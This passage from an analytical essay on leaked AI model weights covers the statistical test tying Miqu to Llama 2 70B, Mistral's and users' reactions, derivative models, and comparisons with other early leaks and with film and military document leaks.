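The method relies on a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the model combines. A programmer could shuffle these units, move their connections to match, and get exactly the same output. Which unit ends up with which role therefore depends on the random numbers the model started with, so unit 5 of one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 5 of another that started separately. When someone makes a new model by continuing to train an old one, the units change gradually but stay in their places.

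For Miqu and Llama 2 70B, the test compared one set of weights in each layer, the "up-projection" weights that feed the hidden units. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the weights from the same layer of both models and write them as two tables with one row per hidden unit. In this architecture each table has 28,672 rows of 8,192 numbers.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one table and every row of the other. This is close to 1 when two rows have the same pattern of large and small values, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
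3. Pair each row in the first table with a different row in the second so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely this pairing follows the original order, and convert the result to a p-value, the probability of such close agreement if the models had started independently.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

Step 4 uses the Spearman rank correlation. If π(i) is the row paired with row i, and h is the number of rows, then:

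r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

With five rows, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives r = 1. The pairing 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 gives differences whose squares add up to 14, so r = 1 − 84 ÷ 120 = 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would be weak evidence with five rows but overwhelming evidence with 28,672, because chance alone would almost never produce it with that many rows. Step 5 uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values from all the layers, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. Weak agreement in many layers can therefore add up to strong evidence.

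The combined p-value for Miqu and Llama 2 70B was below about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to store. Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B with two other models of the same architecture. The p-values were 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin 70B, both ordinary for unrelated models. Sharing Llama 2's architecture therefore does not explain Miqu's result.

There are good reasons to trust the method. On 21 smaller models with documented histories, it gave very small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, was further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2, so even heavy retraining does not necessarily hide a model's descent. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly treated them as independent.

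The test assumes that the training procedure treats all hidden units alike, as the usual procedures do. Shuffling Miqu's units after training would have defeated this version of the test, so a high p-value would not have ruled out descent from Llama 2, but a low one is much harder to explain away. The comparison used a 16-bit conversion of the leaked files made by a user called alpindale, which another user thought contained mistakes. But conversion errors are far more likely to hide a resemblance between thousands of rows than to create one.

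The test shows that Miqu and Llama 2 70B share a starting point, but it cannot identify who did the later training. An outsider's imitation, made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on Mistral's answers, would also have passed. The evidence that Mistral made Miqu is the matching phrases that users had noticed earlier and the acknowledgement by Mensch, who had little reason to claim someone else's imitation as his company's work.

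### A pull request from the chief executive

Meta had responded to the LLaMA leak with takedown requests. Mensch, the head of Mistral, instead opened a pull request titled "Might consider attribution" on the Hugging Face page of miqudev, who was distributing the model without permission. The change enlarged the model card from 491 bytes to about 8.5 kB, and the file history shows that miqudev accepted it.

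The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* took the suggestion as a joke and reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the files. About a year later, all three files were still up. Mistral may have written privately to the customer or to Hugging Face, but it did not publicly demand the files' removal or explain why it left them up. Other users had already copied the files by the time Mensch commented, so a demand would have achieved little and annoyed the developers whose goodwill Mistral had won with its open releases.

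Mistral's leniency had a less obvious drawback, because anyone else holding a customer's copy of a closed model could now see that miqudev had faced no public consequences.

### What users wrote to miqudev and Mistral

Mensch's proposal, *Might consider attribution*, became the most popular discussion in the repository, and its comment counter on Hugging Face reached 106. Much of the thread consists of people enjoying the occasion. Commenters approved the change with "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which programmers write when they accept a colleague's work. Some waved to the audience of an imagined Netflix series about Mistral, and others proposed a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked". One commenter thanked the uploader for a model that could answer short requests in under a minute on a server rented for $30 a month.

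Many of them wanted better files and asked Mensch for the original 16-bit weights, arguing that he had little left to protect. One wrote the request as an elaborate pun in French. Another urged miqudev to post a higher-precision copy because "you have nothing to lose", although miqudev's employer might still have been looking for the leaker.

A user called dog3-l0ver objected at length, writing that Miqu was a stolen early-access model that might have had serious flaws, so Mistral probably had a reason for not releasing it. They asked whether the people demanding open weights had ever donated money to the developers whose free tools they used. IkariDev, the main target, answered that they were poor, had no qualifications and thought it was worth asking anyway. Another user told dog3-l0ver to "cope and seethe" and announced "We won". dog3-l0ver also got a little support from a machine learning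 engineer, who agreed that a company cannot live on donations, and from a user who called leaks "uncool" and praised Mistral's handling of this one.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked the site to take Miqu down unless the uploader explained its origin, fearing that the leak would discourage companies from sharing models. The first replies included a plain "no" and a joke about submitting the ethical concerns to someone's download folder. One user promised to put the files on a torrent, and another to upload them again if they disappeared. A longer reply acknowledged legitimate concerns about copyright and security but called keeping Miqu online a statement against locking such technology in a "corporate vault".

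One participant told the others that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. Meta's reasons for releasing Llama 2 are less clear than that, but someone who believes a leak led a developer to open its next model can regard another leak as a public service.

These discussions are good evidence that an audience rewards leakers, but much weaker evidence of why miqudev leaked the model. The praise came after the leak. Miqudev could have foreseen it, because users of the same site had welcomed the LLaMA torrent, but no message from before the upload shows that miqudev was thinking of it. People who disapproved of the leak also had less reason to visit the page, so the leak was less popular among developers generally than the comments suggest. Much of the praise in the first thread was for Mistral, with users calling Mensch's response a public relations triumph.

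In the Hugging Face discussion *License*, one user who wanted to build on Miqu pointed out that a model without a licence is proprietary by default, so nobody could use it legally. The most careful case for openness was in a request to Mensch in the same discussion. Its writer argued that volunteers can do most of the later work on a model but cannot afford the pretraining, so they depend on a handful of companies for it.

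### Conversions, fine-tunes and merges

The leaked files were in a format meant for running a model. Most training tools expected 16-bit weights, so people spreading the model converted them. Alpindale made one version, and 152334H published another, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, that corrected errors in the first one's layout. Users were already testing the second conversion on 30 January, two days after the leaked files were uploaded.

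This kind of conversion cannot restore the precision that quantization removed. It only writes out the approximate values as 16-bit numbers, so the 48.8 GB 5-bit file grows to about 138 GB without becoming more accurate. 152334H found that the converted model's answer to a test prompt only roughly matched the original's. But the converted model was compatible with more software, and other people could now train it further.

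Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) page dates a first fine-tune of Miqu to 31 January, the day of Mensch's statement. Its developers were Undi and IkariDev, and the latter was also arguing for open weights in the Hugging Face thread and hoping for "a new open sourced base". A Korean version followed on 17 February, according to Featherless AI's *kiqu-70b* (2024). New derivatives were still appearing at the end of June, when Featherless AI's *Nimbus-Miqu-v0.1-70B* (2024) was published as a model for creative writing and role-play.

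Some developers merged existing models instead of training new ones. Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* describes a blend of Miqu and a story-writing model, in which each new weight lies between the corresponding weights of the two. This works only when the models have the same structure and related weights. Miqu descends from Llama 2, so hobbyists could combine it with the many Llama 2 derivatives they already had. Other merges stacked layers. The recipe in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* takes the first 40 of Miqu's 80 layers, then the middle 40, then the last 40. These groups overlap, so 40 of the resulting 120 layers are repeats. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates blocks of layers from Miqu and a different model.

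152334H, who had no right to the weights, had tried to prevent this with a "NOMERGE" licence that forbade combining them with any others without permission. All three merges used 152334H's conversion, with or without permission, and their popularity suggests that the licence, like Mistral's, had little effect.

The credits for both stacked merges list Mistral as the maker of the original, unreleased model, miqudev for the leak, and 152334H for the conversion. The 103-billion-parameter version also includes a recommendation, set between stars, to use Mistral's newer official models. Miqudev received the same kind of acknowledgement as people who had written software or trained models, but under a name that would have little value to them elsewhere.

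Miqu's test results explain some of the excitement. On 30 January, the X user N8 Programs ran it at home and reported a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges emotions in dialogue, according to TechBriefly. VentureBeat described this as approaching GPT-4, then the leading model. Miqu's conversion later averaged 76.59 on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, with 75.49 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and 67.70 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 152334H's own runs, it scored about 74 on MMLU and 70 on GSM8K. A fine-tune published on Hugging Face raised the EQ-Bench score to 84.89.

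These numbers come mostly from enthusiasts, and one high score on a narrow test attracted more attention than the rest. According to The Decoder, early testers found Miqu at least as good as Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most tests. A commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* who had tried Miqu called it a "middle of the road" model that refused too many requests.

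No reliable download count is available. About a year after the leak, 985 users had liked the repository, but likes don't show how many people used the files. On the hosting service Replicate, spuuntries's *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf* recorded 14,100 runs of a single derivative, though one person may account for hundreds of them. For a time, Hugging Face's leaderboard listed 152334H's conversion as private or deleted, and TNTOutburst asked why in *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf marked as private or deleted*. The staff explained that the page lacked a licence tag, and nobody in the discussion mentioned that the weights had leaked.

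### Publicity stunt, grudge or misjudgment

Before Mensch's statement, some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. This was sensible, because on 8 December 2023 the company had announced Mixtral by posting a link to an 87 GB torrent without explanation, which Willison called "a neat marketing trick they've used in the past". A mysterious model with Mistral's prompt format and a punning name looked like another such release. The theory also fits what happened afterwards, since Mistral gained attention and affection while Mensch advertised his next model.

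Mistral handled its earlier surprise releases differently, however. It posted the Mixtral torrent from its own account and three days later published a full description, with a licence that let anyone use the model. Miqu received neither. A commenter bet a dollar that Mistral would release the 16-bit weights within a week, and long afterwards Nexesenex, in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, was still asking for them. A stunt would also have required Mensch to invent a careless customer while he was trying to persuade businesses that they could work with Mistral safely. A quick and good-humoured reaction better explains how the company benefited from the leak than a plan does.

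There is no sign that the leaker had a grudge against Mistral. Such a grudge would have taken the incident outside the definition of a recipient leak. Miqudev's model card contains no complaint or demand. Someone who wanted to hurt the company could have named it and perhaps described how it had built a commercial model on Meta's. The card's phrase about a "potential series" could be a threat of further leaks, but it reads more like a promise to fans, and the repository never received another model. At least one fan seems to have remembered the phrase. On 26 February, the day Mistral announced its closed model Mistral Large, distantquant (2024) opened a discussion on miqudev's page titled *You know what you have to do*. A grudge against the leaker's own employer is harder to rule out, because a leak would have put the employer in breach of its agreement with Mistral whatever the card said.

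The employee might also have thought that sharing the model was allowed, but more likely knew the rule and thought that breaking it would not matter much for an old model. If Mistral really distributed the model "quite openly", a person who received it from a colleague without seeing any terms could have supposed that sharing it was harmless. But an employee who believed this had no need to hide where the model came from, and the card mentioned Mistral only in the name of the prompt format. Thinking that the breach would not matter much would remove a reason for restraint, but it would not explain why the employee chose to upload 116 GB of files.

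The effort put into the upload suggests that the motive was enthusiasm rather than convenience. Someone who only wanted to run Miqu on a home computer needed one file and had no reason to publish it. Miqudev provided three sizes to suit different hardware and wrote instructions to prevent common mistakes. A desire for status is harder to separate from enthusiasm. After Mensch had exposed the leak, miqudev kept using the account, accepted his change, added a video called miku.mp4 to the model card, and on 4 February closed a joke proposal that myzz had submitted in *455*. Someone who cared only about getting the files to other people could have abandoned the account on the first day. Staying to take part in the jokes suggests some pleasure in the attention, though it brought the leaker no credit under their own name.

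All of this assumes that miqudev was the employee. Mensch did not say so, and the employee may have given the files to a friend or a private chat group, and someone there may have uploaded them. In that case the model card and the jokes show the motives of someone who only passed the files on, and the person who broke the agreement left no trace. Neither Mensch nor the press named the employee or the customer. A commenter on Hugging Face asked for the name of "that ex-employee" so that Mistral could credit them properly, but nobody supplied it, and nothing public shows whether the employee had lost their job.

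## Other early leaks compared, including gated releases that held

LLaMA and Miqu both had eager users, but so do many models that never leak. To judge whether enthusiasm matters, this section compares other models that got out early with models that developers shared privately without a known leak. Several well-known incidents were not leaks by recipients. In the remaining cases, a large fan community distinguishes the leaked models better than small files or an expected public release, but there are so few cases that this could be chance.

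### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, with researchers at the company Runway and the German university LMU Munich, and released it in two stages. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers, who had to obtain access before downloading them from Hugging Face, and promised a public release "soon". ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), dated 18 August, reported that just over a thousand researchers had received the model the week before. The public release followed on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

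By then the model was already on 4chan. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes a TechCrunch article in which the journalist Kyle Wiggers reported the early leak and Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called it "unfortunate". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date 17 August, but this may be when users made pornographic images of celebrities with the model, not when it leaked. The entry relies only on Wiggers's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the leak. The model leaked at most two weeks after the first researchers got access, and within about nine days if 17 August is the date of the leak.

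Nobody has publicly identified who first leaked the weights. An approved researcher is the obvious suspect, but people at Runway, LMU Munich, Hugging Face and other collaborating organizations may also have had copies. A download link connected the LLaMA torrent with an approved applicant, but no comparable evidence is known for this leak.

The leak gave the public little more than a few days' early access to the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4, which it described as having "a few extra training steps" compared with version 1.3, the version researchers had received. Someone who only wanted other people to have Stable Diffusion could have waited for the release, but someone who wanted credit for sharing it first had to act before then. This makes status a somewhat better explanation here than it was for LLaMA, whose weights Meta had not promised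 to everyone. But the leaker may not have known the release date, or may have doubted that Stability AI would keep its promise.

The early copy probably made little difference to misuse either. Wiggers found several 4chan threads devoted to AI-generated nude pictures of celebrities. Stability AI's public software included a filter for unwanted images, but Mind Matters pointed out that users could switch it off. Anyone could therefore make such pictures from 22 August without a leaked file.

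Stability AI's later image model SDXL 0.9 also appears to have circulated early, in July 2023, before version 1.0 came out on 26 July. There is no reliable account of who released it, so the comparison below excludes it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and who had the right to publish

In October 2022, Runway published a newer version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on its own Hugging Face page. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, announced the request in a public discussion and invited both companies to reply there "for accountability and transparency". osanseviero repeated that phrase in the LLaMA dispute five months later. Hugging Face added a warning to the page but left the files up, saying it did not know what agreements the companies had with each other.

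Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model", casting the company as a sponsor rather than the owner. Stability AI's legal team then withdrew the request, and julien-c closed the discussion.

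Stability AI's own announcement of the first version supports part of Runway's case, because it credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work. Runway was thus one of the developers, not just a recipient of the files. It could still have broken a private agreement with Stability AI about when to release version 1.5, as one commenter suspected, but neither company published such an agreement. Without one, there is no good reason to count the release as a leak.

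Another commenter made a broader argument that would make nearly every leak of this kind lawful. Version 1.5 was developed by further training versions 1.1 and 1.2, whose licence gives users a permanent right to distribute the model and its derivatives. The commenter concluded that nobody could steal a derivative. But the quoted clauses permit people to distribute derivatives and do not require developers to publish them, so a company that keeps a derivative private has not obviously given it to anyone else.

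The discussion is more useful as evidence of what people think when they already expect a release. Several users defended Runway, saying the public had been promised version 1.5 for weeks. One thanked it for "keeping SAI [Stability AI] at their word". Others accused Runway of trading on a better-known name and called its files a "pirated copy". If a recipient leaks a model that the developer has promised to release, some users will probably see the leaker as enforcing the promise. That leaker could expect more sympathy than someone who published a model that was never meant to be public.

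### Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss before their launches

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, appeared online about a day before its official release on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it had allegedly leaked through a Hugging Face repository and was then available through 4chan. The newsletter gave the size as almost 820 GB, while NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gave 763.84 GB. These are almost certainly the same files, because some programs count a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes instead of a billion, and 763.84 of the larger units equal about 820 of the smaller. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the size fits a complete, unquantized copy.

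The first exposure may plausibly have been an accident. NewBeeNLP wrote that the repository's owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. If so, the owner did not leak the model deliberately, and the people who copied the files to 4chan spread an existing leak. The evidence is thin, however. GenAI360 put "accidentally" in quotation marks, and neither account names the repository's owner. A recipient who meant to leak the model could also have uploaded it to a public repository.

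OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but the reports concern technical details, not weights. On 1 August, *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) described evidence from deleted repositories and configuration files. A configuration file lists a model's dimensions but contains none of its learned numbers. These files pointed to a "mixture of experts" with 128 experts, a design that has many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. According to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*, screenshots preserved the repositories' names, and some of the accounts that held them belonged to OpenAI staff. This again suggests a mistake during preparations for a launch.

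The leaked details were correct. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), published on 5 August, lists 128 experts per layer for the larger model. In one of the post's examples, a user tells the model that details about it have "leaked onto the internet" and asks how many experts it has. The model searches the web until it finds an article with the answer. OpenAI could joke about the leak because it was about to publish everything in the configuration files anyway.

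### Access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The people who accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission could use the model but did not obtain its weights. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited the model to 40 large technology firms to give them time to fix such flaws before attackers exploited them. Partners included Apple, Amazon and Cisco, according to The Decoder.

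The private group that got in that day met on the chat service Discord, and most of what is known about it comes from Bloomberg's report of 21 April. The Next Web described the group's channel as dedicated to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. The group used the credentials of the member who worked for an Anthropic contractor to enter a system that Anthropic reserved for outside vendors. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained that the members then guessed the model's location there, using information about Anthropic's past practices exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

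The contractor may not have been an authorized user of Mythos, since a person with ordinary access would not have needed to guess where the model was. The contractor clearly had permission to use the vendor system, but it is unknown whether that permission covered Mythos. The episode resembles both an insider sharing access with friends and outsiders breaking in.

The group kept using Mythos for two weeks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) argued that this cast doubt on a restricted rollout Anthropic had presented as a safety measure. Bloomberg's source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no sign that the access extended further or affected its own systems. Jungco's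 *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that the vendor's identity was unclear and the investigation was ongoing.

The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the group kept to harmless requests, such as building simple websites, and avoided hacking partly so that Anthropic would not detect them. This does not point to malice, since a curious person who wanted to keep using the model would have been careful too.

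It is harder to explain why someone in the group then gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Secrecy had kept the access open for two weeks and publicity was likely to end it, so a member who cared only about using the model had good reason to stay quiet. The person may have been proud of getting in, or may have wanted to expose Anthropic's poor security.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and each new partner made a leak more likely. His reasoning may well be right, but the Mythos case is not an example of it, because the group got in through a vendor rather than an approved company. More people were in a position to let somebody in than the official list of partners suggested. Lindner also concluded that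 China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success.

Because Anthropic held the weights throughout, it could still cut the group off, a remedy that Meta and Mistral did not have.

### GPT-SW3, OPT-175B and the theft from NovelAI

Successful gated releases attract little attention, but one is reasonably well documented. AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, developed GPT-SW3, a family of language models for Swedish and its neighbouring languages. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-SW3*, wrote that the team first gave the weights to organizations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community who wanted them for research. Staff checked applications by hand, and a licence restricted what recipients could do. The team wanted to learn about the models' flaws before deciding whether to release them openly.

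This stage lasted about six months and "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects", after which the team released the weights publicly. The paper mentions no leak, though it does not specifically rule one out. It also does not give the number of recipients, so nobody can compare the risk per recipient with that of Stable Diffusion. Still, GPT-SW3 apparently stayed within its group for the whole stage, while Stable Diffusion and LLaMA each leaked within two weeks.

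Meta's OPT-175B is a less informative control. Meta offered the language model to researchers on request in 2022, and no leak of it is publicly known. Ekgren and colleagues list it among models whose weights are available for download, but their table does not separate downloads that require approval from those open to everyone. At 16 bits per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 GB, far too much for a home computer of the time to run. The number of people who received it is unknown.

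gpt-oss may be the most interesting control. Many developers were waiting for the models, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, but the known reports describe only repository names and configuration details getting out. OpenAI named at least 21 organizations it worked with before the launch: 14 hosting and software providers, four chip makers, and three early partners, including AI Sweden. It did not say which of them had the files, but it described the early partners as exploring how to host the models on their own premises and fine-tune them, which normally requires the weights.

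In October 2022, outsiders broke into NovelAI, an online service for writing stories and generating images, and stole its models, so this was a theft rather than a leak by an authorized recipient. Yet a commenter in the discussion that julien-c opened defended using NovelAI's models on the same grounds as Stable Diffusion 1.5, arguing that both were derivatives of a free model and that only NovelAI's own source code was off limits. If some users welcome stolen weights as readily as leaked ones, their welcome isn't evidence of how the weights got out or what the first discloser wanted.

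### Comparison of the cases

| Case | Recipients | Time from first distribution to leak | What got out | Was the first discloser authorized? | Evidence of motive | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Just over 1,000 researchers | At most about 14 days | Weights | Unknown | None | Chief executive called the leak "unfortunate" |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Not applicable: Runway was a co-developer | Unknown | Weights | Disputed, then Stability AI withdrew its complaint | Runway's stated wish to make the technology widely available | Takedown request, later withdrawn |
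| NovelAI, October 2022 | None intended | Not applicable | Models and source code | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unknown | About 7 days | Weights | Probably | None from the first discloser | Takedown notices |
| Miqu, January 2024 | "A few" customers, according to Mensch | Unknown, but no more than about 4 months | Quantized weights | Yes, according to Mensch | Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" and the uploader's instructions | Joking request for attribution |
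| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | Unknown, but about 1 day before release | Weights | Unknown | Possibly an accident | Unknown |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | At least 21 named partners, not all necessarily with weights | Unknown, but at least 4 days before release | Technical details | Probably, since OpenAI staff belonged to the accounts | Probably an accident | Example in the launch post |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 40 companies, plus vendors | 0 days | Use of the model | Authorized for the vendor system, but unknown for Mythos | Claimed curiosity, with some fear of detection | Investigation |
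| GPT-SW3 | Unknown | No reported leak in about 6 months | Nothing reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Open release |
| OPT-175B | Unknown | No reported leak | Nothing reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Miqu is the only case in the table in which someone with inside knowledge has publicly said that an authorized recipient leaked the weights. An authorized recipient probably leaked LLaMA too, and may have been responsible for the first Stable Diffusion leak. The Llama 3.1 leak may have been an accident. The motive column is the weakest, because most of its entries report what someone other than the first discloser said or give an explanation that fits the circumstances.

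### Fans, expected releases and home hardware

In seven of these cases, the developer gave, or probably gave, a model's weights to a limited group before or instead of releasing them publicly, so the cases are similar enough to test possible causes of leaks. The weights leaked in four (Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, Miqu and Llama 3.1) and apparently did not leak in the other three (GPT-SW3, OPT-175B and gpt-oss).

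Whether users expected a public release does not distinguish the models that leaked from those that didn't. Users were waiting for Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1, but also for gpt-oss. Meta had not promised LLaMA to the general public, and Mistral has never released the model behind Miqu. Anticipation may affect the motive for a leak more than its likelihood. Leaking a model shortly before its release gives users only a few extra days with it, and the leaker gains mainly the credit for being first. Leaking a model that the developer intends to keep private gives users lasting access, which is a stronger reason for an enthusiast to act.

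Whether a model could run on home hardware does not distinguish the releases that leaked from those that held, either. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, and people ran LLaMA and Miqu at home. But Llama 3.1 405B leaked although almost nobody outside a company or university could use it. Willison quoted Meta as saying it had halved the precision of the weights to 8 bits so that the model would fit on a single server. Downloading the leaked copy at 100 megabits per second would have taken about 18 hours, by which time the official release was close. The smaller versions of GPT-SW3 and gpt-oss could run on home computers but did not leak. Small files probably make a leak more useful and help it spread, but they do not appear to prompt it.

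A strong fan community better explains which models leaked. All four leaked models either came from developers with an eager following or quickly attracted one. Before the leak, more than 10,000 people were testing Stable Diffusion for Stability AI and generating 1.7 million images a day. GPT-SW3 served speakers of a few languages and a small research community. OPT-175B had admirers among researchers but a much smaller public following than later models. gpt-oss was the only model with many fans whose weights stayed private until launch.

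This pattern is still weak evidence. If chance alone picked which four of the seven models leaked, there would be 35 possible sets of four. If five of the seven models have strong followings, five of those sets contain only models with fans, so chance would produce this pattern one time in seven. Leaving out Llama 3.1, whose leak may have been an accident, raises the figure to one in five. Looking at several possible causes also makes it more likely that one will fit by luck.

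It is also unclear whether a large following leads to a leak or results from one. LLaMA owed much of its following to the leak, which let hobbyists run and modify the model. The size of a model's fan community after a leak therefore partly reflects the leak's effects. The number of Stable Diffusion testers is better evidence because Stability AI published it before the public release and, most likely, before the leak.

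A rival explanation is the relationship between developer and recipient. OpenAI's named partners were organizations with contracts and reputations to protect, and many would also want early access to its next model. The recipients of GPT-SW3 worked in a small field where people tend to know one another. Stability AI and Meta, by contrast, sent weights to large or unknown numbers of individual applicants, most of them probably strangers. Miqu fits this explanation less well because the leaker worked for a business customer, though an employee may not share the employer's interest in keeping a supplier happy.

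### Selection bias

These comparisons depend on cases that somebody noticed and reported. Journalists write about weights posted on a public forum, but a copy that a recipient gives to a friend, who keeps it, normally leaves no trace. Mythos is a rare known case of unauthorized sharing that stayed private. Outsiders know the details largely because someone connected with the group talked, and the developer would have found it even harder to notice a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

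Recipients who keep to the terms are just as hard to see. Most of the thousand or so researchers who had early access to Stable Diffusion presumably did, but none of them made the news for it. This is the only leak of weights with a known number of recipients, and if one researcher was responsible, the rate would be about one in a thousand. That probably overstates the risk, since the case is on the list only because the model leaked. If ten releases each went to a thousand people and only one person leaked, the true rate would be one in ten thousand, but counting only the release that leaked would give one in a thousand.

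Uneven attention can also make models with more fans falsely appear more likely to leak. Suppose developers share 20 popular and 20 obscure models with selected recipients, and five in each group leak. If reporters notice all five leaks of popular models but only one of an obscure model, the public record will show five leaks against one, although the risk was the same. This could partly explain why GPT-SW3 has no known leak. A copy on an obscure website might have gone unreported, particularly since few people outside the Nordic countries had a use for the model.

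The effect on motives is perhaps more serious. A person who wants others to have a model, or wants to impress them, has to make the files visible to somebody. A person who wants to save time might copy the weights to a home computer or send them to a colleague whose application is still pending, and neither is likely to become public. A list of famous leaks will therefore overrepresent enthusiasts and status-seekers relative to people who broke the rules for convenience. This matters less for explaining why weights appear on 4chan, since the desire for an audience is part of what needs explaining. It is a bigger problem for a developer estimating how often recipients break its terms, because the most common breaches may be ones that nobody announces.

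## Evidence from leaks of films, games and military documents

Leaks of films and military documents can show more about motive than leaks of models, because investigators caught some of the people responsible and made their explanations or private messages public. In the two best-documented cases, Carmine Caridi shared material with a friend and Jack Teixeira shared it with an online group, and other people spread it further. The evidence from these fields therefore supports doing a favour and impressing friends as motives more than a wish to give something to the world.

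### Insiders and unauthorized film copies

*Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), by Byers, Cranor and colleagues, investigates where pirated films came from. The researchers listed films that had been in the US box-office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003, then removed those that had opened abroad first or lacked complete data, which left 312. A volunteer-run website that indexed film copies on file-sharing networks listed 183 of these films. The researchers downloaded an average of about 5% of each copy and obtained 285 usable samples. Observers then judged the picture and sound and looked for studio markings.

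The researchers attributed a copy to an insider if it met any of five conditions:

- It appeared before the film opened in cinemas.
- It showed signs of unfinished editing, such as microphones hanging into the picture.
- It carried industry text or a visible watermark.
- It combined good camera footage of a cinema screen with sound apparently taken straight from the projector, and it appeared before the DVD or video release.
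- It plainly came from a DVD or video cassette but appeared before the official release in that format.

By this standard, 220 of the 285 samples (77%) came from insiders. But the study counted everyone except the final consumer as an insider, including cinema staff, factory workers, shop assistants, critics and awards judges. Many of them handled films only as part of a routine job, unlike the researchers who applied to Meta for LLaMA.

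Most of these attributions depend on when a copy appeared and how good it was. Only 35 samples had a watermark or text, and at most five showed unfinished picture or sound, so these signs account for no more than 40 of the 220. Some shops sold DVDs before the official date, and the study would have counted a customer who copied one as an insider. Other errors probably made the estimate too low, because leakers could remove markings, a short sample could miss them, and the website often listed copies days or weeks late.

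Copies appeared on average 100 days after a film reached cinemas and 83 days before its DVD release. Only seven films leaked before they opened, although Byers and colleagues noted that downloaders especially valued early copies. A second wave began about a month before DVD release, when factories, distributors and shops had the discs. This suggests that opportunity affected the timing of leaks more than the prestige of being first did. Prestige may still have mattered, because few people could have leaked a film before its premiere.

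The study did not examine motives, and some of the leakers may have wanted money. It mentions a man charged with filming critics' screenings who reportedly ran a lucrative business from home with 11 video recorders. LLaMA and Miqu were free to download from the day they leaked, so profit is a less likely motive for those leaks.

An unfinished version of *The Hulk* reached the internet two weeks before its premiere in June 2003. It came from an advertising firm promoting the film. Kerry Gonzalez, who posted it, was connected to the firm only through a friend. Accounts differ on whether the friend worked there or had got the tape from someone who did. Gonzalez blacked out the security tags, but studio officials reportedly identified the source from what was left of them.

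### Carmine Caridi's awards tapes

Carmine Caridi, an actor, belonged to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars. Studios send Academy members advance copies of films, called screeners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*, the Academy had required members to promise in writing not to share screeners, and the studios had put an identifying mark on every tape. In January 2004, Warner Bros. told the FBI that *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* were available online. The FBI said a digital watermark led it to Caridi.

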